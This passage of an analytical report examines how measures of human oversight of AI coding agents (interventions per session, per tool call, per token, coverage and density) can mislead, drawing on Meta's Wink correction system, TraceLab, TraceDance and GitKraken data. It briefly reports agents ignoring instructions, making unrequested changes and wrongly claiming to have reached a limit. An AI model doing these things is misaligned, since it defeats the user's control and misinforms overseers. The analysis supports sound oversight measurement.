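Suppose that between two periods R(v) changes by a fraction g_v, which is −0.2 for a fall of 20 percent, and that the number of v in each u changes by g_n. Writing the conversion formula for both periods and dividing the later by the earlier gives

1 + g_u = (1 + g_v)(1 + g_n)

For small changes, g_u is close to g_v + g_n, so the trend is the same in both units only if g_n is zero. If events per turn fall by 20 percent while turns per session rise by 25 percent, events per session don't change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If turns per session rise by more than that, events per session rise. Likewise, interventions per tool call among Anthropic's staff fell at the same rate as interventions per session only if the number of calls per session stayed constant.

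To see how much results can differ between units, suppose the developer from the worked session adds a similar feature a month later. The model is now faster and requests more files at once. She types 2 prompts, approves 4 calls and has no reason to interrupt, for a total of 6 oversight events. The agent makes one commit.

| Unit | Original session | Later session | Change in events per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
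| Model steps | 30 | 20 | +12.5% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 40 | −25% |
| Shell commands counted singly, plus other calls | 75 | 75 | −25% |
| File edits | 8 | 8 | −25% |
| Commits | 2 | 1 | +50% |
| Turns | 3 | 2 | +12.5% |
| Tasks | 1 | 1 | −25% |
| Elapsed time | 48 minutes | 36 minutes | 0% |
| Agent working time | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | +12.5% |

A company could report events per task to show growing autonomy, or events per hour of agent work to show growing care, without misstating anything.

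Published data can show the same conflict. An earlier release of *SWE-chat* had 6,000 sessions, and the release of September 2026 has almost 18,000.

| | Earlier release | September 2026 release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63,000 | 229,000 | |
| Tool calls | 355,000 | 2 million | |
| Prompts per session | 10.5 | 12.7 | +21% |
| Tool calls per session | 59 | 111 | +88% |
| Prompts per 100 tool calls | 17.7 | 11.5 | −35% |

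People seem to direct agents more closely if one counts by session and much less closely if one counts by call. The growth formula links the two results, since 1.21 / 1.88 is about 0.65. However, these figures don't show that anyone changed their habits, because at least two-thirds of the sessions in the later release weren't in the earlier one and may come from different kinds of developers and projects.

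Some measures of autonomy only restate the ratio between two units, such as model calls and turns. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, found that agents initiated 87 percent of GitHub Copilot's model calls and users initiated 13 percent. They define a turn as beginning with exactly one user-initiated call, so the users' share is 1 divided by the average number of model calls per turn. Their totals of 95.1 million turns and 760.5 million model calls give 8 calls per turn, or a users' share of 12.5 percent. If the average turn grew to 16 calls, the agents' share would rise to 94 percent, even if every user typed as much as before.

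The conversion factor can also change from day to day. Copilot sessions averaged 23 to 29 tool calls on weekdays and 28 to 34 at weekends, when turns also contained more calls. Prompts per tool call therefore fall every weekend, even though each turn still has one prompt. The researchers suggest that developers may take on more ambitious work when nobody interrupts them.

### An experiment at Meta

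Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, tested a system at Meta that automatically corrects coding agents. While an agent works, a second model regularly reads the record of what the agent has done. If the agent has ignored instructions, got stuck in a loop or repeatedly misused a tool, the system adds a corrective message that the user doesn't see. For 15 days, the researchers turned the system on for half of the traffic and left it off for the rest.

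| Measure, per session | Change with the system on | p-value | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer interventions | −4.2% | 0.014 | −7.5% to −0.9% |
| Tokens | −5.3% | 0.003 | −8.8% to −1.8% |
| Agent execution time | −4.3% | 0.073 | −9.0% to +0.4% |

Nanda and colleagues call interventions per session a direct measure of the human oversight required, and they conclude that agents worked more autonomously. They publish p-values but not confidence intervals, so the intervals in the table are calculated from the p-values, assuming that the estimated changes are normally distributed. A p-value of 0.014 puts the estimate 2.46 standard errors from zero. For a change of 4.2 percentage points, one standard error is therefore 4.2 / 2.46, or 1.7 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

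The interval for interventions excludes zero but ranges from a fall of less than 1 percent to one of more than 7 percent. The result also depends on the unit. Interventions per token rose 1.2 percent (0.958 / 0.947), while interventions per hour of agent execution barely changed.

The rise per token is too small to be reliable. Its interval depends on how strongly the errors in the two estimates are correlated, and they probably are to some extent, since longer sessions tend to have more interventions and more tokens. If the errors were uncorrelated, the interval would run from about −4 to +6 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, it would run from about −1 to +3.5 percent, and it would exclude zero only with a correlation above 0.95. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interventions per session fell. It gives no evidence that interventions per token fell, though it doesn't rule out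 a small fall.

Such a result is unsurprising given how the system works. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in a session, 20 of them in a pointless loop, and an engineer steps in 4 times. If the system stops the loop after 5 calls and the engineer still steps in 4 times, interventions per 100 calls rise from 4 to 4.7. The agent wasted fewer calls, but by this measure it seems to need more supervision. Nanda and colleagues also found that a correction sometimes leads the agent to stop and ask for the user's input, which adds turns, so a count of all human turns could rise while a count of interventions fell.

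In a separate test, the choice of unit hardly mattered. The researchers ran the detector alone on some sessions and with corrections on others. It found misbehaviour in 18.6 percent of 3,864 checks without corrections and in 15.1 percent of 4,168 checks with them, a fall of 19 percent. Detections per trajectory, the full record of an agent's work that the detector reads, fell from 1.01 to 0.83, or 18 percent. The two falls are similar because trajectories had about the same number of checks in both groups, averaging 5.4 without corrections and 5.5 with them.

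The unit still affects how certain that fall looks. Nanda and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00003, which comes from treating every check as a separate observation. But the checks came from only 1,470 trajectories, and an agent stuck at one check is likely to be stuck at the next. If all the checks in a trajectory gave the same result, the p-value would be about 0.08. The true p-value lies between the two.

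### Comparing groups of users

Changing the unit can also change which group of users seems to supervise agents more closely. It can reverse the order of two products, as it does for Claude Code and Codex in the logs collected by Zhu and colleagues.

*SWE-chat* compares vibe coding sessions, defined as those in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, with sessions in which people and agents both wrote some. In Claude Code sessions of every kind, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. By that measure, people who let the agent write almost everything oversee it as actively as other users. Users put more prompting effort into each committed line when they were vibe coding.

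Part of that difference comes from dividing by all committed lines, including those the user typed. A developer who types 60 of 100 committed lines herself needs to prompt the agent only for the other 40. She would have fewer prompts per committed line than someone who prompted for all 100, even though she controlled every word of the lines she typed. Time also contributes, because the median vibe coding session took 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, against 5.5 minutes for shared sessions. Users who sent prompts at the same hourly rate in both would therefore send nearly twice as many per line when vibe coding.

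The gap between groups is larger in the June 2026 study of Claude Code. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. In typical sessions, a novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

| Unit | Novice sessions | Expert sessions | Novice ratio divided by expert ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
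| Prompts per turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompts per 100 actions | 20 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Prompts per 1,000 words of output | 1.7 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

Prompts per turn can't differ, because each turn is defined as starting with one prompt. The other two rows suggest that novices direct Claude much more closely, but the expertise rating suggests the opposite, because Claude rated users as more expert if they gave precise directions, specified what to check and corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who can't program but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce. One such prompt may give her more control than five vague ones. Novice sessions reached verified success 15 percent of the time, about half the rate of more expert sessions.

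Some of the gap between novices and experts in prompts per action comes from differences in the work and the users. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up in expertise was associated with 9 percent more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41 percent more, compared with 140 percent in the raw figures. If novices give 20 prompts per 100 actions, experts would then give about 14 instead of 8.

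Converting actions per prompt into prompts per action is risky, because the inverse of an average usually differs from the average of the inverses. Suppose one session has 2 actions per prompt and another has 50. The average is 26 actions per prompt, which inverts to 3.8 prompts per 100 actions. But the sessions had 50 and 2 prompts per 100 actions, which average 26. The geometric mean avoids the problem. It gives √(2 × 50) = 10 actions per prompt and also 10 prompts per 100 actions, which are the same rate. Anthropic's chart of actions per prompt marks geometric means. If the figures of 5 and 12 are those means, inverting them is sound, although the results describe typical sessions and not all actions taken together.

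### Pooled ratios and averages of session ratios

An analyst can combine data from many sessions in two ways. A pooled ratio divides the total number of oversight events by the total number of units. An average of session ratios calculates each session's ratio and then averages them. Suppose one session has one event in 2 tool calls and another has one event in 198. The pooled ratio is 2 / 200, or 1 percent. The session ratios are 50 percent and about 0.5 percent, so their average is about 25 percent.

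The pooled ratio is also an average of the session ratios, but one that gives each session a weight in proportion to its number of calls. The two are related by

pooled ratio = average of session ratios + Cov(r, N) / N̄

where r is a session's ratio, N is its number of calls, N̄ is the average number of calls per session, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if longer sessions tend to have lower ratios. If the ratio had no relation to length, the two results would be equal. They are also equal when the unit is the session itself, since every session then has the same weight. That makes interventions per session simpler to interpret in this one respect than interventions per tool call.

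The pooled ratio better measures how much human input agents get per action. If every call carries the same small risk, a regulator worried about agents acting unsupervised should want this figure. The average of session ratios describes how people behave in a typical session, which matters more to a designer deciding how often to show a permission prompt. If a few people run most of the sessions, that average mostly describes them, so the analyst should average over users instead.

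The two can also give different trends. Suppose short sessions always have 2 events in 10 calls, long ones always have 4 events in 200 calls, and the share of long sessions rises from 10 to 20 percent between two months.

| | 10% long sessions | 20% long sessions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled events per 100 calls | 7.6 | 5.0 | −34% |
| Average of session ratios, per 100 calls | 18.2 | 16.4 | −10% |
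| Events per session | 2.2 | 2.4 | +9% |

Behaviour within short and long sessions has not changed, so an analyst who reported the ratio separately for each kind would find no trend.

Many studies publish only averages and medians. Dividing the average number of prompts per session by the average number of calls gives the pooled ratio for those sessions, but dividing medians generally does not. In the Copilot study, the averages of 6.1 turns and 43.6 tool calls per session give 14 prompts per 100 calls. The study's overall totals give 12.3. They also imply more turns and calls per session than the published averages, so the two sets of figures probably cover different samples.

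Dividing one median by another doesn't reliably give the typical number of prompts per tool call. Copilot sessions had a median of 3 turns and a median of 13 tool calls, which would make 23 prompts per 100 calls, but the session with the median number of turns may not be the one with the median number of calls. In the TraceLab data, the averages give 9 prompts per 100 calls, the session medians give 4, and the median of 2 calls per turn would give 50. A reader with only the TraceLab medians might place the typical level of direction anywhere between 4 and 50 prompts per 100 calls.

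Averaging over turns also leaves out turns with no tool calls, because they have no ratio of prompts to calls. These were at least a quarter of the TraceLab turns, and they include the questions and short exchanges where the person does most of the talking. The pooled ratio still counts the prompts from these turns in its numerator.

### Coverage and density

The conversion formula works for density but not for coverage. Coverage is the share of units with at least one event, so its numerator changes with the unit. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in 10 turns of 10 calls each, and a developer approves 10 of the calls. Coverage by call is 10 percent. Coverage by turn is also 10 percent if all the approvals fell in one turn, but 100 percent if each turn had one. The density is 10 approvals per 100 calls and one per turn in both cases. Converting coverage requires knowing where the events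 fell, and published totals don't include that.

Coverage also stops responding once most units have an event. If events fall at random with an average of d per unit, then

coverage = 1 − e^(−d)

Doubling the density from 0.1 to 0.2 events per unit raises coverage from 10 to 18 percent, but doubling it from 3 to 6 raises coverage only from 95 to 99.8 percent. A company at 6 events per unit could therefore halve the attention it gives each session and report almost the same coverage. Real events cluster more than random ones because a session that goes wrong gets several corrections, and this makes coverage lower than the formula gives.

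Under Anthropic's rule, an interruption ends the turn, so no turn can have more than one, and coverage and density are equal when measured per turn. If 9 percent of turns are interrupted, there are 9 interruptions per 100 turns. The two differ when measured per session. If each session has four turns, and each turn has an independent 9 percent chance of being interrupted, the density is 0.36 interruptions per session, and the coverage is 31 percent, the share of sessions with at least one interruption.

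Density and coverage differ most when one act of oversight applies to many actions. Suppose a developer approves a plan after reading it, and the agent carries it out in 40 tool calls without asking again. The density is 2.5 oversight events per 100 calls. Coverage is 100 percent if approving the plan counts as human involvement in every call that follows from it, and zero if each call needs its own approval to count. Another developer who approves no plan but answers one prompt during 40 calls has the same density and 2.5 percent coverage.

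Density measures how much human input the agent received for its work, and so how much of people's time supervision takes. Coverage measures how much the agent did without anyone having a say. A rule that requires a person to authorise every payment calls for coverage, since ten approvals of one payment don't make up for nine payments that nobody saw. An employer deciding how many agents one person can supervise needs density.

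Counting a plan as covering all 40 calls assumes that the agent kept to it. Nanda and colleagues ran classifiers on 42,920 records of agents' work at Meta. The classifiers flagged 16 percent for failing to follow the user's instructions and 6.6 percent for making changes nobody had requested. The classifiers make mistakes, and the researchers required only that at least 80 percent of their flags be correct. Still, some calls made under an approved plan will fall outside it. If 10 of the 40 calls changed files the plan didn't mention, the developer's approval covered 75 percent of the calls. An analyst can find those 10 only by comparing the plan with the text of each call.

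## Comparing figures from different agent products

Claude Code and Codex have different tools, logs, default settings and users. If one has a higher oversight ratio, the reason could be any of these differences or closer attention from its users. Two sets of published data show how much the result depends on what the analyst counts.

### Claude Code and Codex

In the TraceLab data, Zhu and colleagues counted the model steps that a user message started, leaving out the first step of each session. There were 16,927 in Claude Code and 17,033 in Codex. The two products received almost the same number of these follow-up prompts, but over very different amounts of activity:

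| Follow-up prompts per | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tool calls | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| 100 model steps | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| Million tokens of output | 175 | 189 |
| Session | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Session, if each compaction began a new one | 5.7 | 6.0 |

People seem to direct Claude Code twice as closely as Codex per tool call, but Codex 1.7 times as closely as Claude Code per session. The order reverses because the average session had 53 tool calls in Claude Code and 183 in Codex. Most of Codex's lead per session disappears if each compaction is counted as starting a new session, because Codex compacts more often. The two products are close when measured per output token, but this comparison is rough because the two companies' models split text into tokens differently.

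Claude Code still has more follow-up prompts per tool call than Codex after two adjustments that raise Codex's figure. The table with these step counts covers about 5,000 fewer Codex steps than the dataset contains, even after allowing for the first step of each session. If people had started all the missing steps, Codex would have 7.6 follow-up prompts per 100 calls. Also leaving out Codex's write_stdin calls, which mostly wait for a running command, would raise the figure to about 10, still below Claude Code's 11.9. Counting shell commands could still reverse the order, but the public data omit the text needed to count them.

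Even a reliable ranking of the products per call doesn't show that people oversee Codex less closely. Of the 43 developers, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both and 6 used only Codex. If those six gave their agents unusually long jobs, their habits would look like a feature of the product. The public data include a pseudonym for each developer, so an analyst could compare how each of the 16 people who used both products worked with each one. That would remove differences between people, but someone might still choose Codex for one kind of work and Claude Code for another.

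The count also omits messages that people typed while the agent was working. Codex made 17 tool calls for every follow-up prompt and Claude Code made 8, so Codex users may have had more time to type such messages. If they did, the count understates their involvement more than that of Claude Code users. The default logs for both products also omit approvals.

### Messages that no person wrote

A model receives each message with a role, and a person's instructions have the role "user". Harnesses also use this role for their own messages, such as reminders, instructions for a particular skill, and "heartbeats", which prompt the agent at scheduled times. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated people's messages from the harness's when building tests of agents' behaviour from 252,557 sessions recorded over six weeks. Of these sessions, 75,076 came from Claude Code and the rest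 from OpenClaw, an agent that people mainly use for communication, scheduling and other personal or office tasks.

People wrote about 75 percent of the user messages in Claude Code and 31 percent of those in OpenClaw. Dividing the published averages per session gives these ratios:

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages per 100 tool calls | 14.9 | 48.2 |
| Human-written messages per 100 tool calls | 11.1 | 14.9 |
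| All user messages per 100 agent turns | 32.9 | 79.9 |
| Human-written messages per 100 agent turns | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| All user messages per session | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Human-written messages per session | 5.8 | 3.3 |

An "agent turn" here appears to be one model step. If every user message counts, OpenClaw's users seem to direct their agent more than three times as closely per tool call as Claude Code's users do. The gap shrinks to about a third if only human-written messages count, and it disappears when measured per model step. Claude Code's users wrote 76 percent more messages per session.

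Heartbeats make the error worse, because a scheduled message can start work when nobody is present. If an agent wakes every half hour to check a mailbox, each run begins with a "user" message. An analyst who treats user messages as oversight would count every run as overseen, although a person may not have looked at any of them.

Even with the harness's messages removed, the remaining ones aren't equivalent. Someone who asks OpenClaw to move a meeting is assigning work, while someone who tells Claude Code to stop editing the wrong file is correcting the agent. Min and colleagues report the number of messages but not their purposes, and they haven't released the sessions, so outside analysts can't sort the messages by purpose.

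The name of a harness also doesn't identify the model. Most of the agents in TraceDance ran on the Doubao Seed 2.0 models from ByteDance, where several of the researchers work. Even so, its Claude Code sessions resemble TraceLab's, with 52 tool calls per session against 53. If a person's prompt opened every TraceLab session, its Claude Code users sent 13.8 prompts per 100 tool calls, about a quarter more than the 11.1 human-written messages per 100 in TraceDance. Some of the TraceLab prompts could be harness messages, which would bring the two figures closer.

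An automated system can have user messages without a person writing any of them. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly launched Claude Code to write fast programs for graphics processors. It ran 253 sessions, and its prompts contained no text written by a person. Counting every message in the user role gives at least 253 prompts, while counting only those written by a person gives none. Neither count includes the three times people intervened by discarding some of the system's work and returning to an earlier point.

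Harness makers can prevent this confusion by recording each message's source separately from its role. According to Min and colleagues, the open-source coding agent OpenHands and the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software Inspect already do this.

### Tools, settings and users

In TraceLab, each product's three most-used tools account for more than 80 percent of its calls. In Claude Code, these tools run commands, read files and edit files. In Codex, they run commands, write to a running command and apply patches. None of Codex's three is a file-reading tool, so its agents presumably read most files through the shell.

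Products also differ in how easily an analyst can exclude harmless calls. In the worked session, the analyst can exclude the seven file reads by tool name, which raises the ratio from 20 to 24 oversight events per 100 calls. If the reads had gone through the shell, they would have the same tool name as commands that delete files. Without the text of the commands, the analyst couldn't exclude them, and the ratio would stay at 20.

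Default permission settings change the numerator. Four of the worked session's eight oversight events were approvals. If the same session had run in auto mode and the classifier had allowed those four calls, the ratio would have fallen from 20 to 10 events per 100 calls, even though the developer typed the same prompts and made the same interruption. Auto mode is now the default on some of Anthropic's plans, so two companies on different plans may have different approval rates only because their staff kept the defaults.

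Users and tasks can matter more than either. Besides the automated system, Oliaro and colleagues tested a general-purpose coding agent that a person directed mostly by asking questions. Over 16 sessions, the agent made about 11,500 tool calls and received 162 human messages, or 1.4 per 100 calls, about a tenth of the rate for Claude Code in TraceLab. Per session, however, it received more messages than Claude Code, about 10 compared with about 7.

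The low rate of human messages per call came partly from how the researchers set up the agent. Whenever it tried to stop, a program checked whether it had met its goal and, if not, sent it back to work, so a person didn't have to type "keep going". The few messages people did send still mattered. Oliaro and colleagues found that every large gain in speed followed a question that sent the agent to a different part of the problem or rejected its claim to have reached a limit.

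### Events that one product doesn't export

An analyst can't compare products if one of them doesn't supply the events. GitKraken, a company that makes tools for developers, rates how autonomously each developer uses AI on a scale from 0 to 100. The formula in GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* is

score = min(I / P, 1) × 100 × M

where I is a developer's agent activity, P is the 90th percentile of that activity across the organisation, and M is a factor set to 0.75 by default. The activity comes from tool results in longer Claude Code and Codex sessions. GitKraken leaves out Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, because Cursor's event stream doesn't expose the tool calls in each session in a form it can score.

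A developer who gives all her work to Cursor's agent gets a score of 0, the same as a developer who never uses an agent. If she switches to Claude Code and works the same way, her score rises. The change reflects which product exports its events, but her manager could easily mistake it for a change in how she works.

The scale also prevents comparisons between organisations. If a developer's agents produce 500 tool results and her organisation's 90th percentile is 500, she scores 75, which GitKraken calls strong. In an organisation whose 90th percentile is 2,000, the same activity scores 19, which GitKraken calls low. If everyone's activity in an organisation doubles, nobody's score changes, so a company that watched only its average score would miss the increase.

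GitKraken's definition of a longer session is also ambiguous. The threshold is at least 10 tool calls in one place and at least 10 distinct tools in another. The worked session, with 40 calls to three tools, meets the first threshold but not the second. The difference is large in practice because Claude Code and Codex both make most of their calls with three tools.

The score doesn't count human events, so it isn't an oversight ratio. A developer could approve every call in a 50-call session and still receive a high score for autonomy.

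### Definitions that change

The same event name can also mean different things in two versions of a product. In version 2.1.216, Anthropic changed how Claude Code logs some permission decisions. If a permission prompt failed for a technical reason, such as an invalid reply from a program built with the Agent SDK, earlier versions logged it as a refusal by the user. Claude Code now logs the failure as "config", the label for decisions made without a person. In SDK sessions, if a user interrupts while a request is waiting, it now logs "user_abort" instead of "user_reject".

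Suppose an SDK program makes 100 permission requests. Rules settle 80, the user allows 10 and refuses 4, the user interrupts during 2, and 4 fail:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| config | 80 | 84 |
| user_temporary | 10 | 10 |
| user_reject | 10 | 4 |
| user_abort | 0 | 2 |
| Share of requests with a user label | 20% | 16% |
| user_reject as a share of requests with a user label | 50% | 25% |

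The user behaved the same way in both columns, but a company that upgraded between two reports would see human decisions fall by a fifth and the refusal rate halve. An analyst might not connect this with the upgrade, since Claude Code's telemetry leaves out the version number by default. It also leaves out how each session started, which an analyst needs to separate SDK sessions from interactive ones.

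Software updates can also change the denominator. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code could overcount tokens when an organisation routed its requests through certain gateways, adding roughly one extra request's worth for each additional usage report in a response. For affected organisations, the same work would have fewer recorded tokens after the upgrade, and so more oversight events per token.

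Claude Code alone offers two ways of counting sessions. Its session counter rises whenever a session starts, including when someone resumes an old one or opens the dashboard for managing agents. Its session identifier stays the same when a developer resumes a session in the ordinary way. If a developer starts one conversation, resumes it twice this way, opens the dashboard once and sends 12 prompts in all, the counter gives 4 sessions with an average of 3 prompts each, while the identifier gives 1 session with 12 prompts. An analyst can filter out the dashboard by its label, but has to decide whether to count the resumed sessions separately.

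A third difficulty is that products from the same company can use the same event names but different logging rules. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's Claude desktop app, exports tool_decision events like Claude Code's, but Anthropic says Cowork follows the rules for Agent SDK sessions. If a rule in the user's personal settings forbids a command and the agent tries it five times, an interactive Claude Code session logs five "config" rejections. Under the SDK rules, the same attempts are logged as five refusals by the user, even though she was never asked.

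Newer versions of the desktop app add the auto mode classifier's verdict to Cowork's telemetry, so an analyst studying automatic approvals can separate many of the calls that the classifier checked from other calls labelled "config". But some auto mode calls have no verdict, so a call without one may still have been checked.

### Shared names for telemetry

Some of these problems would disappear if every product used the same names for the same events. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, is developing such names for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has nine named operations, including calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, and defines fields for the model, the token count and the conversation ID.

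The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new format for chat histories, a new operation for invoking a workflow, and a division of agent invocations into two kinds. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. The conventions still had the status "Development" in August, and the new repository had no official release.

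Claude Code exports its telemetry through OpenTelemetry's software, but its data is still not directly comparable with other products' data. Most of its events have names specific to Claude Code, such as "claude_code.tool". Its documentation also lists a field called gen_ai.system, which version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced with gen_ai.provider.name. An analyst who searched several products' data for the new field would miss Claude Code's model requests. Keeping the old name follows OpenTelemetry's advice that existing software should not change the version it uses by default until the conventions are stable.

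Standard names would make tool calls easier to find, but the number of calls would still depend on how each agent groups its commands. None of the conventions' nine operations is a person's approval, refusal or interruption, so the conventions would do more to standardise denominators than numerators. Message text is optional, and a message's role doesn't identify its author. A conversation identifier can refer to a session or a thread, so companies can start new conversations at different points.

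### Miles per disengagement

Self-driving cars show that a shared unit isn't enough to make figures comparable either. Since the 2010s, California has required companies that test these cars on its public roads to report the miles driven in autonomous mode and the number of disengagements. A disengagement is when autonomous mode ends because the system detects a failure or because the test driver must take over immediately for safety. Miles per disengagement is an inverted oversight ratio.

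A mile does better than any unit of an agent's activity on most of the five tests. It is the same length for every company, and nobody can change the total by splitting or merging miles. Yet companies and journalists found disengagement rates hard to compare. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement, based on 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles. Waymo reported about 13,000, based on 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles. If disengagements happen independently at a constant rate, a 95 percent confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. That range includes Waymo's figure, so the data can't show which company had the better rate.

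The roads differed too. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued in 2020 that miles on quiet roads are a poor guide to how a car would cope in a busy city. Waymo also said that year that the metric gave little insight into its system's abilities. Both companies had an interest in how people judged their cars, but the objection doesn't depend on that, because easy miles raise the rate just as easy tool calls lower the number of interventions per call.

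The number of disengagements depended on judgement, because each company decided whether safety had required the driver to take over. Apple's report for 2018 showed about one disengagement per mile. From July of that year, the rate was about one per 2,000 miles when Apple counted only the disengagements it considered important. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will also report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait.

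In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would replace the disengagement report with reports of more specific events, such as system failures. A comparable change for coding agents would be to count defined events, such as an agent deleting files outside its project, alongside a general rate of human intervention.

### Comparisons that hold

An organisation can compare one product's figures over time if it counts the same events in the numerator, keeps the same unit and permission defaults, and measures a stable group of users doing similar work. It should switch on the labels for the version and for how sessions start. When an upgrade changes a definition, the organisation can keep some users on the old version for a week while others move to the new one. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their figures gives an estimate of how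 much of the change comes from the logging.

Experiments within one product are stronger still. In the test of Meta's correction system, the two halves of the traffic ran over the same period, so changes in logging or in the season would have affected both and could not easily explain the difference in interventions per session.

An analyst can soundly compare two products when people use both for the same tasks and the analyst recounts the logs by one rule. Since the number of tasks is then equal, the ratio of the products' oversight events per task equals the ratio of their total oversight events. The number of tool calls doesn't affect this comparison, so only oversight events need a common definition.

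Suppose the same developers complete 20 tasks with each of two products. Product A's logs contain 60 user messages and 400 tool calls. Product B's logs contain 110 user messages, 50 of which the harness wrote, and 600 tool calls, 150 of which only wait for a command to finish.

| What one counts | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages per 100 tool calls | 15 | 18.3 |
| Human-written messages per 100 tool calls | 15 | 10 |
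| Human-written messages per 100 tool calls, without the waiting calls | 15 | 13.3 |
| Human-written messages per task | 3 | 3 |

The developers wrote 60 messages for each product. The two products differ on every figure per tool call, and which one has the higher figure depends on what the analyst leaves out. The number of messages per task is the same for both.

The permission settings must also match, or the analyst should report prompts and approvals separately. Half of the developers should start with each product, since they learn something about a task the first time they do it. The analyst should also report how many tasks succeeded. If Product A completes 18 of the 20 tasks and Product B completes 12, 60 messages for each product come to 3.3 per successful task for A and 5 for B.

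Some of the tools for such a recount already exist. Zhu and colleagues have released the software that converts Claude Code and Codex logs into one format, with a row for each model step. An organisation that ran it on its own logs would still have the original text, which the public TraceLab data lack, and could use it to remove the harness's messages and split shell commands from both products by the same rule. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, so the organisation would have to save them before then. Anthropic also warns that their format changes between versions.

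Oliaro and colleagues came close to this design when they compared their two approaches to writing fast programs. Both approaches used the same task, tests and type of machine in the same week. The agent that people directed with questions produced a program 1.13 times as fast as an established one, while the fully automated system levelled off at half the established program's speed. Because the task was the same, the result shows that the approach with more human direction also did better, which messages per tool call can't show. It doesn't show that human direction was the only cause, because the comparison covers one task and the two systems also differed in their tools and in the information they gave the model.
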